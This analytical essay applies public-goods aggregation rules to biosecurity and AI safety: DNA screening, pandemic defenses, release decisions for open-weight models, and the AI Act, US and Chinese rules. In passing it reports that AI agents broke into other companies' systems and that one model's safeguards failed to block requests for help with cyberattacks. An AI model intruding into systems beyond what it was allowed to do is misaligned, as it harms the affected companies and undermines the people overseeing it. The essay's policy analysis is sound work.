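Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that DNA synthesis screening software did not reliably detect. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer and used them to test four screening programs. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers on patches. The updated programs detected, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely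 to work like the originals.

The team did not make the proteins, so the study measures how well software recognizes the designs, not how many would be dangerous. The team still found a weakness early enough for developers to address it before it became public.

Finding the weakness and writing the patches were close to best-shot goods, since one team and a few developers did the work for the whole industry. Each provider then had to use an updated program, and a provider with an old program or none gained nothing. Providers that rely on an online screening service could get the patch quickly, because the developer can update the service for all of them at once. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which would help identify outdated programs.

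Google DeepMind is taking a different approach with SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-generated protein designs without impairing the proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept. The mark could help providers judge where an order came from, but only if the makers of design tools adopt it, so their participation matters as well as the providers'.

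### Drugs, surveillance, respirators and lamps

Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* summarizes a RAND study's argument that biology favors attackers. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Attackers can also choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.

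Defenses that work against many pathogens reduce this advantage. People can install them before anyone identifies the threat, so the invention lead can be decades long, and the protection margin depends mainly on adoption. The table applies the four-question test to several such defenses. The classification is illustrative and does not come from published work.

| Defense | Who benefits first | Closest rule for the group | Does partial coverage help? |
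|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-spectrum drugs | The patient | Summation, if treatment reduces spread | Yes |
| Pathogen surveillance | Everyone who receives the warning | Better shot once an outbreak spreads, weaker link where it starts | Yes, but gaps delay the warning |
| Respirators | The wearer | Threshold for ending an outbreak | Yes |
| Far-UVC lamps | Everyone in the room | Threshold for ending an outbreak | Yes, especially in crowded rooms |

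A broad-spectrum drug works against a range of viruses or bacteria. One laboratory can invent it for everyone, and each treated patient can benefit even if nobody else has the drug. The main exception is resistance, because careless use in one country can breed resistant strains that spread to others. Keeping a drug effective is therefore closer to a weakest-link good than supplying it is.

Surveillance means looking for pathogens in patients, sewage or travelers. Although Sandler lists it as a weakest-link good, a partial network can provide early warning. Suppose an outbreak starts in one of 100 cities and spreads to one more each week, in random order. If ten cities have monitoring that detects it on arrival, the warning comes on average about eight weeks after the outbreak starts. With 30 cities, the delay is just over two weeks, and with all 100 there is none. Most of the gain comes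 from the first few monitoring sites, provided they share what they find.

Moulange also argues that tools for tracing an engineered pathogen to its source clearly favor defenders, because they can deter attackers and don't help anyone make a weapon. One excellent forensic laboratory could serve many countries, so tracing is close to a best-shot good.

A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters air, protects a nurse or power-plant worker from the first day they wear it, whatever other people do. Ending an outbreak takes wider use. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and a respirator cuts both the wearer's chance of catching the disease and their chance of passing it on by 80%. The outbreak would then shrink if about 70% of people wore one at every contact. If only half did, each infected person would still infect about 1.6 others.

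Far-UVC lamps give off a form of ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes and appears to do little harm to skin and eyes. One lamp helps everyone in the room, including people who refuse masks or vaccines. The building's owner pays for it, but visitors and the people they later meet get much of the benefit, so owners may install too few lamps.

Defenses that are inadequate alone can be enough together. Suppose half of all infections in the same outbreak happen in rooms that could have lamps, and the lamps prevent 80% of those infections. Each case would then infect 1.8 people instead of three. If half the population also wore respirators, and the two effects were independent, the number would fall to about 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. This works only if factories have already made the lamps and respirators, since a defense that needs no new invention can still take years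 to produce and install.

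## AI developers and governments: safety research, release decisions and uneven rules

AI development combines the best-shot and weakest-link rules, much as software and biology do. One laboratory can discover how to make AI models safer, but every developer has to use the discovery, and any one developer can release a dangerous model whatever the others do.

### Three kinds of safety work

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI safety work into aggregate effort (also called summation), weakest link and single best shot. Its example of aggregate effort is joint work on standards for assessing safety. Its weakest-link example is basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI, since an unsafe system built in one country could harm all the others. For best shot, it suggests advances such as formal verification,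 which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

The four-question test supports the best-shot example but splits or softens the other two.

| Safety work | If one actor does nothing | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a verification method | No change if another laboratory finds it and shares it | Best shot |
| Writing an assessment standard | Others can do the work | Summation |
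| Following the standard | That developer's models go untested | Weakest link, if a failure can spread |
| Monitoring AI in every country | Unsafe work there may go unnoticed | Weaker link |

Blomquist and colleagues compare assessment standards with controls on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where a deep cut in one country could make up for a shallow one elsewhere. Developers can share the work of writing a standard in the same way, but extra tests at one company do not make another company's untested model safer. Blomquist and colleagues recognize this problem when they warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules.

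Monitoring fits the weakest-link model less closely because a gap in a country with no large data centers adds less risk than a gap in one where companies train the strongest models. Safety is a weakest-link good only when a failure can harm people who have never used the model, as when a model helps someone write a computer worm. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice doesn't meet that condition, since it harms the people who rely on it.

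### Why a discovery may stay secret

Discovering a safety method is a best-shot good only if the discoverer shares it, and adopting the method is not a best-shot good, because each developer has to build it into its own models. Suppose three developers, working alone, would discover a method after 2, 4 and 7 years, and each needs another year to build it in. If the first shares the method, all three have it in their models after 3 years. If each keeps its discovery secret, the group has to wait 8 years for its slowest researcher, as with a weakest-link good.

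Developers have a reason to keep safety research secret because it often also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model can help people supervise it and also build more powerful and riskier applications. Work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product. Sharing such work helps a company's competitors, and a government may fear that it helps a rival state.

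Suppose a method costs a company $10 million to develop. It is worth $15 million to the company if kept secret and $8 million if rivals have it too, and sharing it would be worth $100 million to everyone else. The company will develop the method and keep it secret. If a law forced it to share, the company would expect to lose $2 million and would not develop the method. Paying it slightly more than $7 million to share would leave everyone better off. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a worry in the report that calling safety a public good could discourage private investment if companies have to bear the costs and give away the results.

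Some safety work is easier to separate from capability. The report lists tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. A company loses little by sharing these, but it also gains less from paying for them, so free riding is more likely. Companies will pay for research that is entangled with capability, but then want to keep it to themselves. Public funding therefore probably does more good for separable work, while paying companies to share probably does more good for entangled research.

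For entangled work, Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a method's main principles while protecting sensitive details. They think countries with advanced AI and no major rivalries could take the lead in sharing, but acknowledge that the most advanced countries are currently competing.

### When one release is enough

In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became the country's most hated pest.

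Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to describe what can go wrong when any member of a group can act for all of it. Each member estimates whether an action would do good and goes ahead if the answer seems to be yes. Even if everyone means well and their estimates are right on average, the most optimistic member decides what happens. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of n members has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

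1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to developers deciding whether to release a model that would do more harm than good.

| Developers able to release it | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 80 | 55% | 98% |

A single developer can cause harm by releasing a dangerous model, so prevention is a weakest-link defense that requires every developer to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group does too little. A treaty against dangerous releases that required unanimous approval could face both problems, because one government could block it and one developer could still release a dangerous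 model.

The formula assumes independent errors. Developers who rely on the same safety tests tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, 80 developers would be no more likely to release the model than one. On the other hand, the formula leaves out self-interest. A company that expects to profit from releasing a model has a reason to believe the model is safe.

Members can reduce the danger without talking to one another by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In the paper's main example, an action has a true value of −1, and each member's estimate of it has a typical error of 1. If four members each act whenever their own estimate is positive, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. If true values in general are centered on zero and vary as much as the errors do, the best policy for a group of four is for each member to act only on an estimate above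 1. That lowers the chance that someone takes the harmful action to about 9%, but it also lowers the chance that someone carries out an action worth +1 from almost 100% to 94%.

A majority vote lowers the risk further. If five members acted separately, the harmful action would happen 58% of the time, but a majority would approve it only 3% of the time. Voting works only if the outvoted members accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the planet when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the others decide, and ask whether the other four should let it vote.

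*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record favors people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues consider this objection and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse only offset an opposite bias. This reply does not show that the curse usually does harm, but the case for caution is stronger when nobody can undo the action, as with publishing an AI model.

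### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, loses control over who uses it. The most capable models are closed, usable only through the developer's own service, but open-weight models are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Open models are further behind in cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares closed models with GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. That estimate dates from October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

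These gaps give defenders an invention lead of roughly three to seven months. The real lead may be longer for companies that use their own models privately before releasing them.

Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

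| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

An attacker can choose the most capable model available, so the danger depends on the highest score. Moonshot lowered its model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but the highest score among these open models fell only about half as much, from 90.5% to DeepSeek's 85.7%. One company's restraint helps only until its model is no better for attackers than the next one. If Moonshot had removed enough material to lower its score to 50%, the highest score would still have been 85.7%.

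Even so, Moonshot achieved its aim of not extending what freely available models could do in this area. The removal may not last, since people who download the weights can train the model further, perhaps on the material Moonshot left out. It is still likely to last longer than teaching a model to refuse. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

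That examination also shows how little time outsiders may have to test a model before its weights are published. According to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Eleven days may be enough for a first round of tests, but Moonshot could have published the weights whatever the results.

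### How many developers have to agree

Only a few companies can afford to train a model at the frontier, which should make agreement easier. With the payoffs from the weakest-link experiments, a developer in a group of five would need to be 84% confident that each of the others would make a full effort before making one itself, compared with about 95% for a student with 15 partners. Five companies can also watch one another more closely than 190 governments can.

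But the number of companies that can reach any fixed level of ability grows as costs fall. By Raschka's measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the first publicly available model to score 323 on the index, in early June 2026. By the beginning of December, both Moonshot and Amazon had published the weights of models that scored at least as high. An agreement between companies at the frontier in June would have needed more members within six months. After the weights came out, no agreement among developers could have controlled that level of ability, because anyone with enough computing power could run the models.

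Suppose five companies can build a certain dangerous model today, the number doubles every year, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. As in the table above, the chance that at least one releases it is 23% if only today's five can ever build it, and 98% once 80 companies can, four years from now. An agreement among the first five, if they keep it, removes the early risk but barely reduces the later one.

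Such an agreement can still give defenders time to prepare. They would have three months if the leading companies withheld a dangerous ability and outsiders took that long to reach it. An operator who took 87 days to install a patch, the median that Moody's found for exploited flaws, would finish with less than a week to spare if the patch was ready on the first day.

Countries that do not build frontier models share the risks, but Blomquist and colleagues note that they may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own development, much as poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their growth. Climate negotiators responded with "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not equal ones. The weakest-link rule gives some support for this approach in AI, since a country that only uses models cannot make the release decisions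 that endanger everyone. The rule also supports the report's warning that describing safety as everybody's job could leave the leading developers with too little responsibility.

### Rules that stop at different borders

The European Union, the United States and China have each drawn the boundary of their rules in a different place.

| Rules | Who they cover | Force | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
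| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Law, with fines | Research before release, military use, models never offered in the EU |
| US accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | Voluntary | Every other developer |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Law | Research, internal use, services offered only abroad |

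The EU law has the widest formal reach, covering general-purpose models from American and Chinese companies, including free models. It places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", such as testing them for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that would take ten times the limit to train today could be matched by one trained below the limit in just over two years. The European Commission can change the limit or designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, but it must first notice that the limit is missing such models.

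The Act works mainly by setting conditions on access to European customers. This can influence companies far away, just as access to American laboratories can influence DNA suppliers abroad. The Act has less effect on a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe, and blocking an official download page does not remove copies people have already made.

The American accord has fewer members and depends on their goodwill. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier reported that their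 AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The accord may reach further than the other two sets of rules in one respect. An agent can break into another company's systems during testing, before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, so a promise to prevent that is useful even if its developer never releases the model. But an audit of whether a model works as its designers intended doesn't show whether publishing it is wise, because a model that works as intended can still help an attacker.

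Microsoft and Amazon attended the accord's signing but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two months later Amazon published Ergo. The signatories also disagree about open models. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). These companies have commercial interests at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while the three that did not sign sell access to closed ones. Some of the disagreement may still be sincere. If so, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the developer most optimistic about open release makes the choice for everyone.

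China's measures focus on what the public in mainland China can see and use, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. This gives the government strong control over Moonshot's app at home, but the measures do not address the main risk to other countries, which is that foreigners can download the model's weights.

National laws could remove the unilateralist's curse within each country by taking the decision away from individual companies. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can recreate the curse among nations, because the government with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Suppose 20 governments each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly permitting a release that a company in their country wants to make. The chance that at least one permits it is 64%, the same as if there were no laws and 20 companies each had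 a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. Minimum standards that apply in every country would address this, but they take time to negotiate.

### The power of a single supplier

If many governments struggle to agree, relying on one very capable company or country to protect everyone may seem better. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", meaning actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. A great power might develop safety methods and enforce standards for its own benefit, which would also make other countries safer.

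The objection to relying on a sole supplier is that one able to protect everyone may also be able to threaten everyone. A country that can move an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle move one toward an enemy, and an AI that finds flaws for people to fix can also find flaws to exploit. A sole supplier can favor its friends, charge what it likes or write standards that preserve its lead. It may also make an honest mistake that nobody else can correct. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting alone may provoke one another into racing ahead, which would undo some of the safety they provide.

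Having several suppliers makes a defense more likely to arrive in time, but each additional supplier could also misuse the technology behind it. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing to produce the defense in time and a 2% chance of misusing the technology, all independently. A second supplier cuts the chance of having no defense from 20% to 4% and raises the chance of misuse from 2% to about 4%. The second supplier is worth having unless misuse would be more than eight times as bad as going without the defense. A third brings much less benefit for about the same added risk, and is worth having only if misuse would be less than 1.7 times as bad. Rival suppliers might deter one another from misuse, which would favor having more of them, or they might race, which would favor fewer.

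Another answer is to share the defense without sharing the system that produced it. A company can use a powerful closed model to find a flaw and then publish only the patch. Others can inspect the patch, install it and keep using it even if the company later becomes hostile. This makes them less dependent on the company but leaves it as powerful as before. Outside auditors or a group of governments would still need some authority over how it uses the model.

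That reply is weaker for defenses that the supplier has to keep running. If one country operated the only system able to detect and stop AI-driven attacks, the others would depend on that country every day, and it could switch off their protection during a dispute. They would then have good reason to pay for a second system, even a slower and less capable one.

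## Ways to speed up protection that depends on everyone

Relying on one supplier gives it power over everyone else, but it can also cut the wait for protection from months to hours. Most other ways to speed up a weakest-link defense leave the work with many separate actors and try to get the last of them to act sooner.

### One supplier instead of many adopters

When a browser updates itself, the wait for a fix depends on the browser's maker instead of the slowest user. Suppose 190 firms take 43 days each, on average, to install a fix. Under the exponential model, the last one finishes after about 250 days. A software maker that could install the fix for all of them in a day would save more than eight months.

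Building protection into a product that everybody buys has a similar effect. A benchtop DNA synthesizer that refuses unscreened jobs needs no action from its owner. But if the machines last ten years, some without the protection may still be running a decade after new ones include it.

The main drawback of central supply is that one mistake can reach everybody. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. The insurance company Parametrix put the losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

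Repairing the computers took much longer than crashing them. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again. One company's error had left thousands of organizations with computers to repair, and each recovered at its own speed.

A supplier can limit such damage by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited perhaps an hour longer for the update, a short delay compared with 43 days. CrowdStrike promised staged releases after the outage. Staging works well against errors that show up immediately, but an attacker who tampered with an update could program the harm to begin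 after the last stage.

### Money or direct help for the slowest

Where no supplier can do the work for everyone, richer members can help poorer ones. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, show that whether this increases protection depends on the aggregation rule. In their model of two countries that differ only in wealth, a transfer to the poorer country raises protection under weakest link, as long as it does not make their incomes equal. Under best shot, the same transfer lowers protection because it takes money from the richer country, which supplies the protection. This suggests directing aid toward adopting a defense rather than inventing it.

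Donors can send money or provide the protection themselves, as the United States did when it sent medical teams to Asia during the SARS outbreak of 2003. Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared the two approaches in *Weakest-link public goods* and found that money can leave both donor and recipient better off than aid in kind if they are equally good at producing the protection.

*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) tested both kinds of aid on 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair of students had 10 tokens, divided unequally. They could first give tokens to each other, either as money or as a direct contribution to the other's defense. Each then divided what was left between private spending and their own defense, and the weaker defense set the level of protection for both. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that, in theory, the kind of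 aid would make no difference and protection would always reach 3.

The table gives the average level of protection in the last 20 of 30 rounds.

| Tokens (rich, poor) | Money only | Aid in kind only | Either allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25, 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.36 |
| 8.25, 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

Giving money worked better than giving aid in kind when the two players were nearly equal, mainly because the pairs wasted less on mismatched contributions. Aid in kind worked better when one player was much poorer, largely because poor players who received money spent too much of it on themselves. Rich players who could give either preferred aid in kind, even though this was not always in their interest when the other player was nearly their equal.

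Aid was also in the donor's interest. In the very unequal pairs, the payoff tables imply that without aid the rich player would earn 19 and the poor player 9. If the rich player gave away 3 tokens, the rich player could earn 27 and the poor player 25.

Helping the slowest member brings protection sooner only until another member becomes the slowest. On Anarchia, where the three landowners need one, two and nine years to finish, helping the third finish in two years would protect the island seven years sooner. Further help for the third would achieve nothing unless the second sped up too. Paying whoever is last also gives members a reason to fall behind. Donors can reduce this problem by basing payments on a country's income instead of how far behind it is.

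### Treaties that pay reluctant members

A treaty can set such payments in advance. In *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) study stable treaties, meaning those that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Without payments, no stable treaty raises protection, because the country that wants the least protection would lose by doing more, like Ana when costs were unequal. If members can pay one another, at least one stable treaty raises protection and leaves every country better off, including those that do not sign.

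Whether everyone will sign depends on how the countries differ. The table gives illustrative calculations for two groups of four countries. A country that wants *b* units of protection values each unit at *b*, and providing *q* units costs a country q²/2.

| Units each country wants | Protection without a treaty | Best level for the group | Total gain from reaching it | Is a treaty of all four stable? |
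|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Yes, with payments |
| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 4 | 18 | No |

In the first group, moving from 3 units to 4 leaves each reluctant country 0.5 worse off and the keen one 3.5 better off. The keen country can easily compensate the others. It also has to stay in the treaty, because protection would fall back to 3 if it left.

In the second group, the reluctant country needs 4.5 in compensation, and the other three gain 22.5 in total. But if one of those three left, the remaining members would still raise protection to 3.67, and the one that left would benefit without paying. Staying is therefore worth only 0.39 to each of the three, so together they will pay at most 1.17.

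A smaller treaty between the reluctant country and one of the three keen countries would be stable. It would raise protection from 1 to 3 and produce a total gain of 16, out of a possible 18. The other two keen countries would match that level of protection without paying compensation, so each keen country would prefer that another one sign.

The published version of the paper, Caparrós and Finus (2020), reports that treaties tend to produce small gains when differences between countries make them stable. Actual treaties can also require little. Arce M. and Sandler note that countries in the Helsinki Protocol, a 1985 agreement to cut sulfur emissions by 30%, had on average made two-thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted. Sulfur cuts are not a weakest-link good, but the example suggests that the number of countries that sign a treaty is a poor measure of its effect. A treaty meant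 to speed up a defense must also save more time than it takes to negotiate.

### Minimum standards, taxes and binding promises

A government with authority over everyone can use the law instead of payments. Varian compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, the responsible person pays for a failure however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if their effort fell below a standard that a court sets.

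Strict liability can remove the victims' reason to be careful. Suppose Ana has to compensate Ben and Chloe fully whenever their shared system fails. Ben and Chloe are then equally well off whether it fails or not, so they make no effort. Under weakest link, the system is then certain to fail whatever Ana does. Varian credits John Brown's 1973 work with showing that strict liability is generally inadequate here, and proves that a negligence rule can support the best level of effort.

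In the earlier example with unequal costs, the best level was 2.15 units each, but Ana would stop at 1.61. Suppose a court sets the standard at 2.15, and Ben and Chloe meet it. Stopping at 1.61 would save Ana 0.11 in effort, but the system would then fail 20% of the time, and she would owe the others 2 for each failure. She would owe 0.40 on average, which is more than she would save, so she meets the standard.

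A legal standard of effort works only if the court knows the right level, which depends on everyone's costs, and can observe each person's effort. The careless person must also be able to pay. Varian notes that worse equilibria remain even then, although the standard gives people a clear level of effort to expect from one another.

When a defense is late, the standard would be a deadline. A deadline can hurry a firm that keeps postponing a patch. An actor that lacks money or skilled workers, such as a landowner who can't afford to drain a marsh, also needs help, because a fine for missing the deadline won't provide either.

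Where no court has authority, a group could try taxes and rewards that members accept voluntarily. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no such scheme can guarantee the efforts that are best for the group, voluntary membership and a balanced budget all at once. Members who leave still benefit from the others' security, which limits how much the scheme can charge those who stay.

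Their proof includes an approximate version of weakest link. With one setting of their formula, a scheme can meet all three conditions only for groups of up to 43 members. The limit rises as the approximation gets closer to a strict minimum, because a member who leaves and cuts back then harms its own security more. A group above the limit needs outside money or compulsion, or has to accept less than the best level of protection.

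Mistrust needs a different remedy, because members may hold back even when everyone is able to contribute. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) propose that each member make a binding promise to match the lowest contribution among the others. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, would hold each member's deposit and spend it automatically. Nobody would then risk contributing more than the rest, the risk that led students to choose the lowest effort in the weakest-link experiments.

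Such promises would also be kept if everyone contributed nothing. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that members judge a set of promises by the best outcome it allows, so in practice the program would have to select the highest level that fits all the promises. The program could also move money much more easily than it could check whether a clinic had vaccinated anyone.

### Exclusion and tipping

A group can also threaten to cut off members that fall behind. A company can disconnect a supplier that misses a patching deadline, and countries can refuse to trade with those that stay outside a treaty. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes experiments in which groups that could exclude players from the shared defense were able to reach the best outcome.

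Exclusion works best as a threat that nobody has to carry out. A group that excludes someone loses their trade or services, and the excluded party may have less money to catch up. The group is also safe only if it can keep the danger out. Many countries restricted travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Caparrós and Finus question how well this can work for long in a connected world.

Sometimes recruiting only some members of a group is enough, because their participation makes it worthwhile for the rest to join. Economists call this tipping. Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther have studied it using the example of airlines that transfer bags to one another. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that another airline didn't screen, so screening is worth more to each airline when the others do it too.

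Suppose screening costs each of ten airlines 80. It is worth 100 to an airline if all the others screen, and each one that doesn't reduces that value by 5%. If nobody else screens, the value is 63, so nobody starts. Once five airlines screen, it is worth 81 to a sixth, and the rest follow. A subsidy of 3 each would be enough for five airlines to start together, and it could end once the others had joined.

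Tipping works only if partial adoption does some good. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the first nine airlines would gain nothing until the tenth joined, so subsidizing five would not lead the rest to join one by one. Even in the example, an airline whose screening cost more than 100 would never join voluntarily. So even when tipping brings in most of a group, the last few members may have to be paid or legally required to join.

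### Containing failures

Containment reduces the need to wait for the last member by limiting how far a failure can spread. For example, a hospital can separate its medical equipment from its office computers, so that an intruder who gets into one cannot reach the other.

Suppose a network has 100 computers, each worth 1, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each. If one break-in ruins the whole network, the expected loss is 63. Dividing the network into ten sealed groups of ten reduces the expected loss to 9.6, and sealing off every computer reduces it to 1, even though each computer is still just as easy to break into.

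Containment can also start quickly, because the first hospital to divide its network benefits whether or not others do the same. But dividing a network blocks useful connections as well as attacks. If doctors need test results from another part of the network, someone has to leave an opening or carry the results across by hand. The barriers can fail too, and a flaw that opens all of them would let an attack spread as before.

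Containment between organizations also gives each one less reason to help the others. Once Ana's failure no longer endangers Ben, he may stop paying for her security, and she may stay exposed for longer. So containment can protect most of a group sooner but leave its poorest members worse off, unless the others help them for some other reason.

### Starting with the slowest defense

A group that cannot shorten a long adoption time can start earlier. Starting earlier matters most when the group cannot begin every defense at once. The following argument and figures are illustrative.

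Suppose a government has two equally valuable defenses, each against a different threat. One follows the weakest-link rule and takes eight years to adopt. The other follows the best-shot rule and takes six months. The government can start one now and the other in two years. Both threats will arrive in nine years.

| Started now | Slow defense ready | Fast defense ready | Result when the threats arrive |
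|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defense | Year 8 | Year 2.5 | Both are ready |
| Fast defense | Year 10 | Year 0.5 | The slow defense is a year late |

The slow defense has to start within a year, but the fast one could wait until the middle of year 8. AI strengthens the case for waiting if it makes the fast work cheaper. If that work costs $10 million today and the price halves every year, it will cost $2.5 million in year 2 and less than $80,000 in year 7. The cost of installing equipment in every town will probably fall more slowly, because much of the work depends on local people and institutions. The government still shouldn't leave the fast defense until the last moment, since AI progress may slow or the threat may come early.

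The order matters less if nobody knows when the threats will arrive. Starting with the slow defense delays the fast one by two years near the beginning, while starting with the fast defense delays the slow one by two years, from year 8 to year 10. If the threats are equally likely to arrive at any time, these delays are equally bad, and only the falling cost of the fast work favors starting with the slow defense. If the danger is growing, the later delay is worse, so the slow defense should come first. But if the fast defense guards against something that could happen next month, it should come first.

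A more serious objection is that early adoption may lock people into a defense against the wrong threat. It is hard to predict what attackers will be able to do eight years from now, especially if AI speeds up invention. Once every town has installed a system, its owners and suppliers may also resist replacing it.

Suppose today's design has a 50% chance of suiting the threat that arrives. Waiting two years would raise the chance to 80% but make the defense a year late. If the right defense is worth 100 when it is on time, starting now is worth 50 on average. Waiting is better only if a year of exposure would destroy less than 37.5% of the defense's value.

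The government may be able to start now and still wait for better information before choosing a design. Much of the work of adopting a defense, such as training installers, building clinics or setting up a way to deliver updates, is useful against many threats. If five of the eight years go to this general work and three to a particular design, the government can start the general work now and choose the design in year 6, with six more years of evidence about the threat. It would still finish by year 9.
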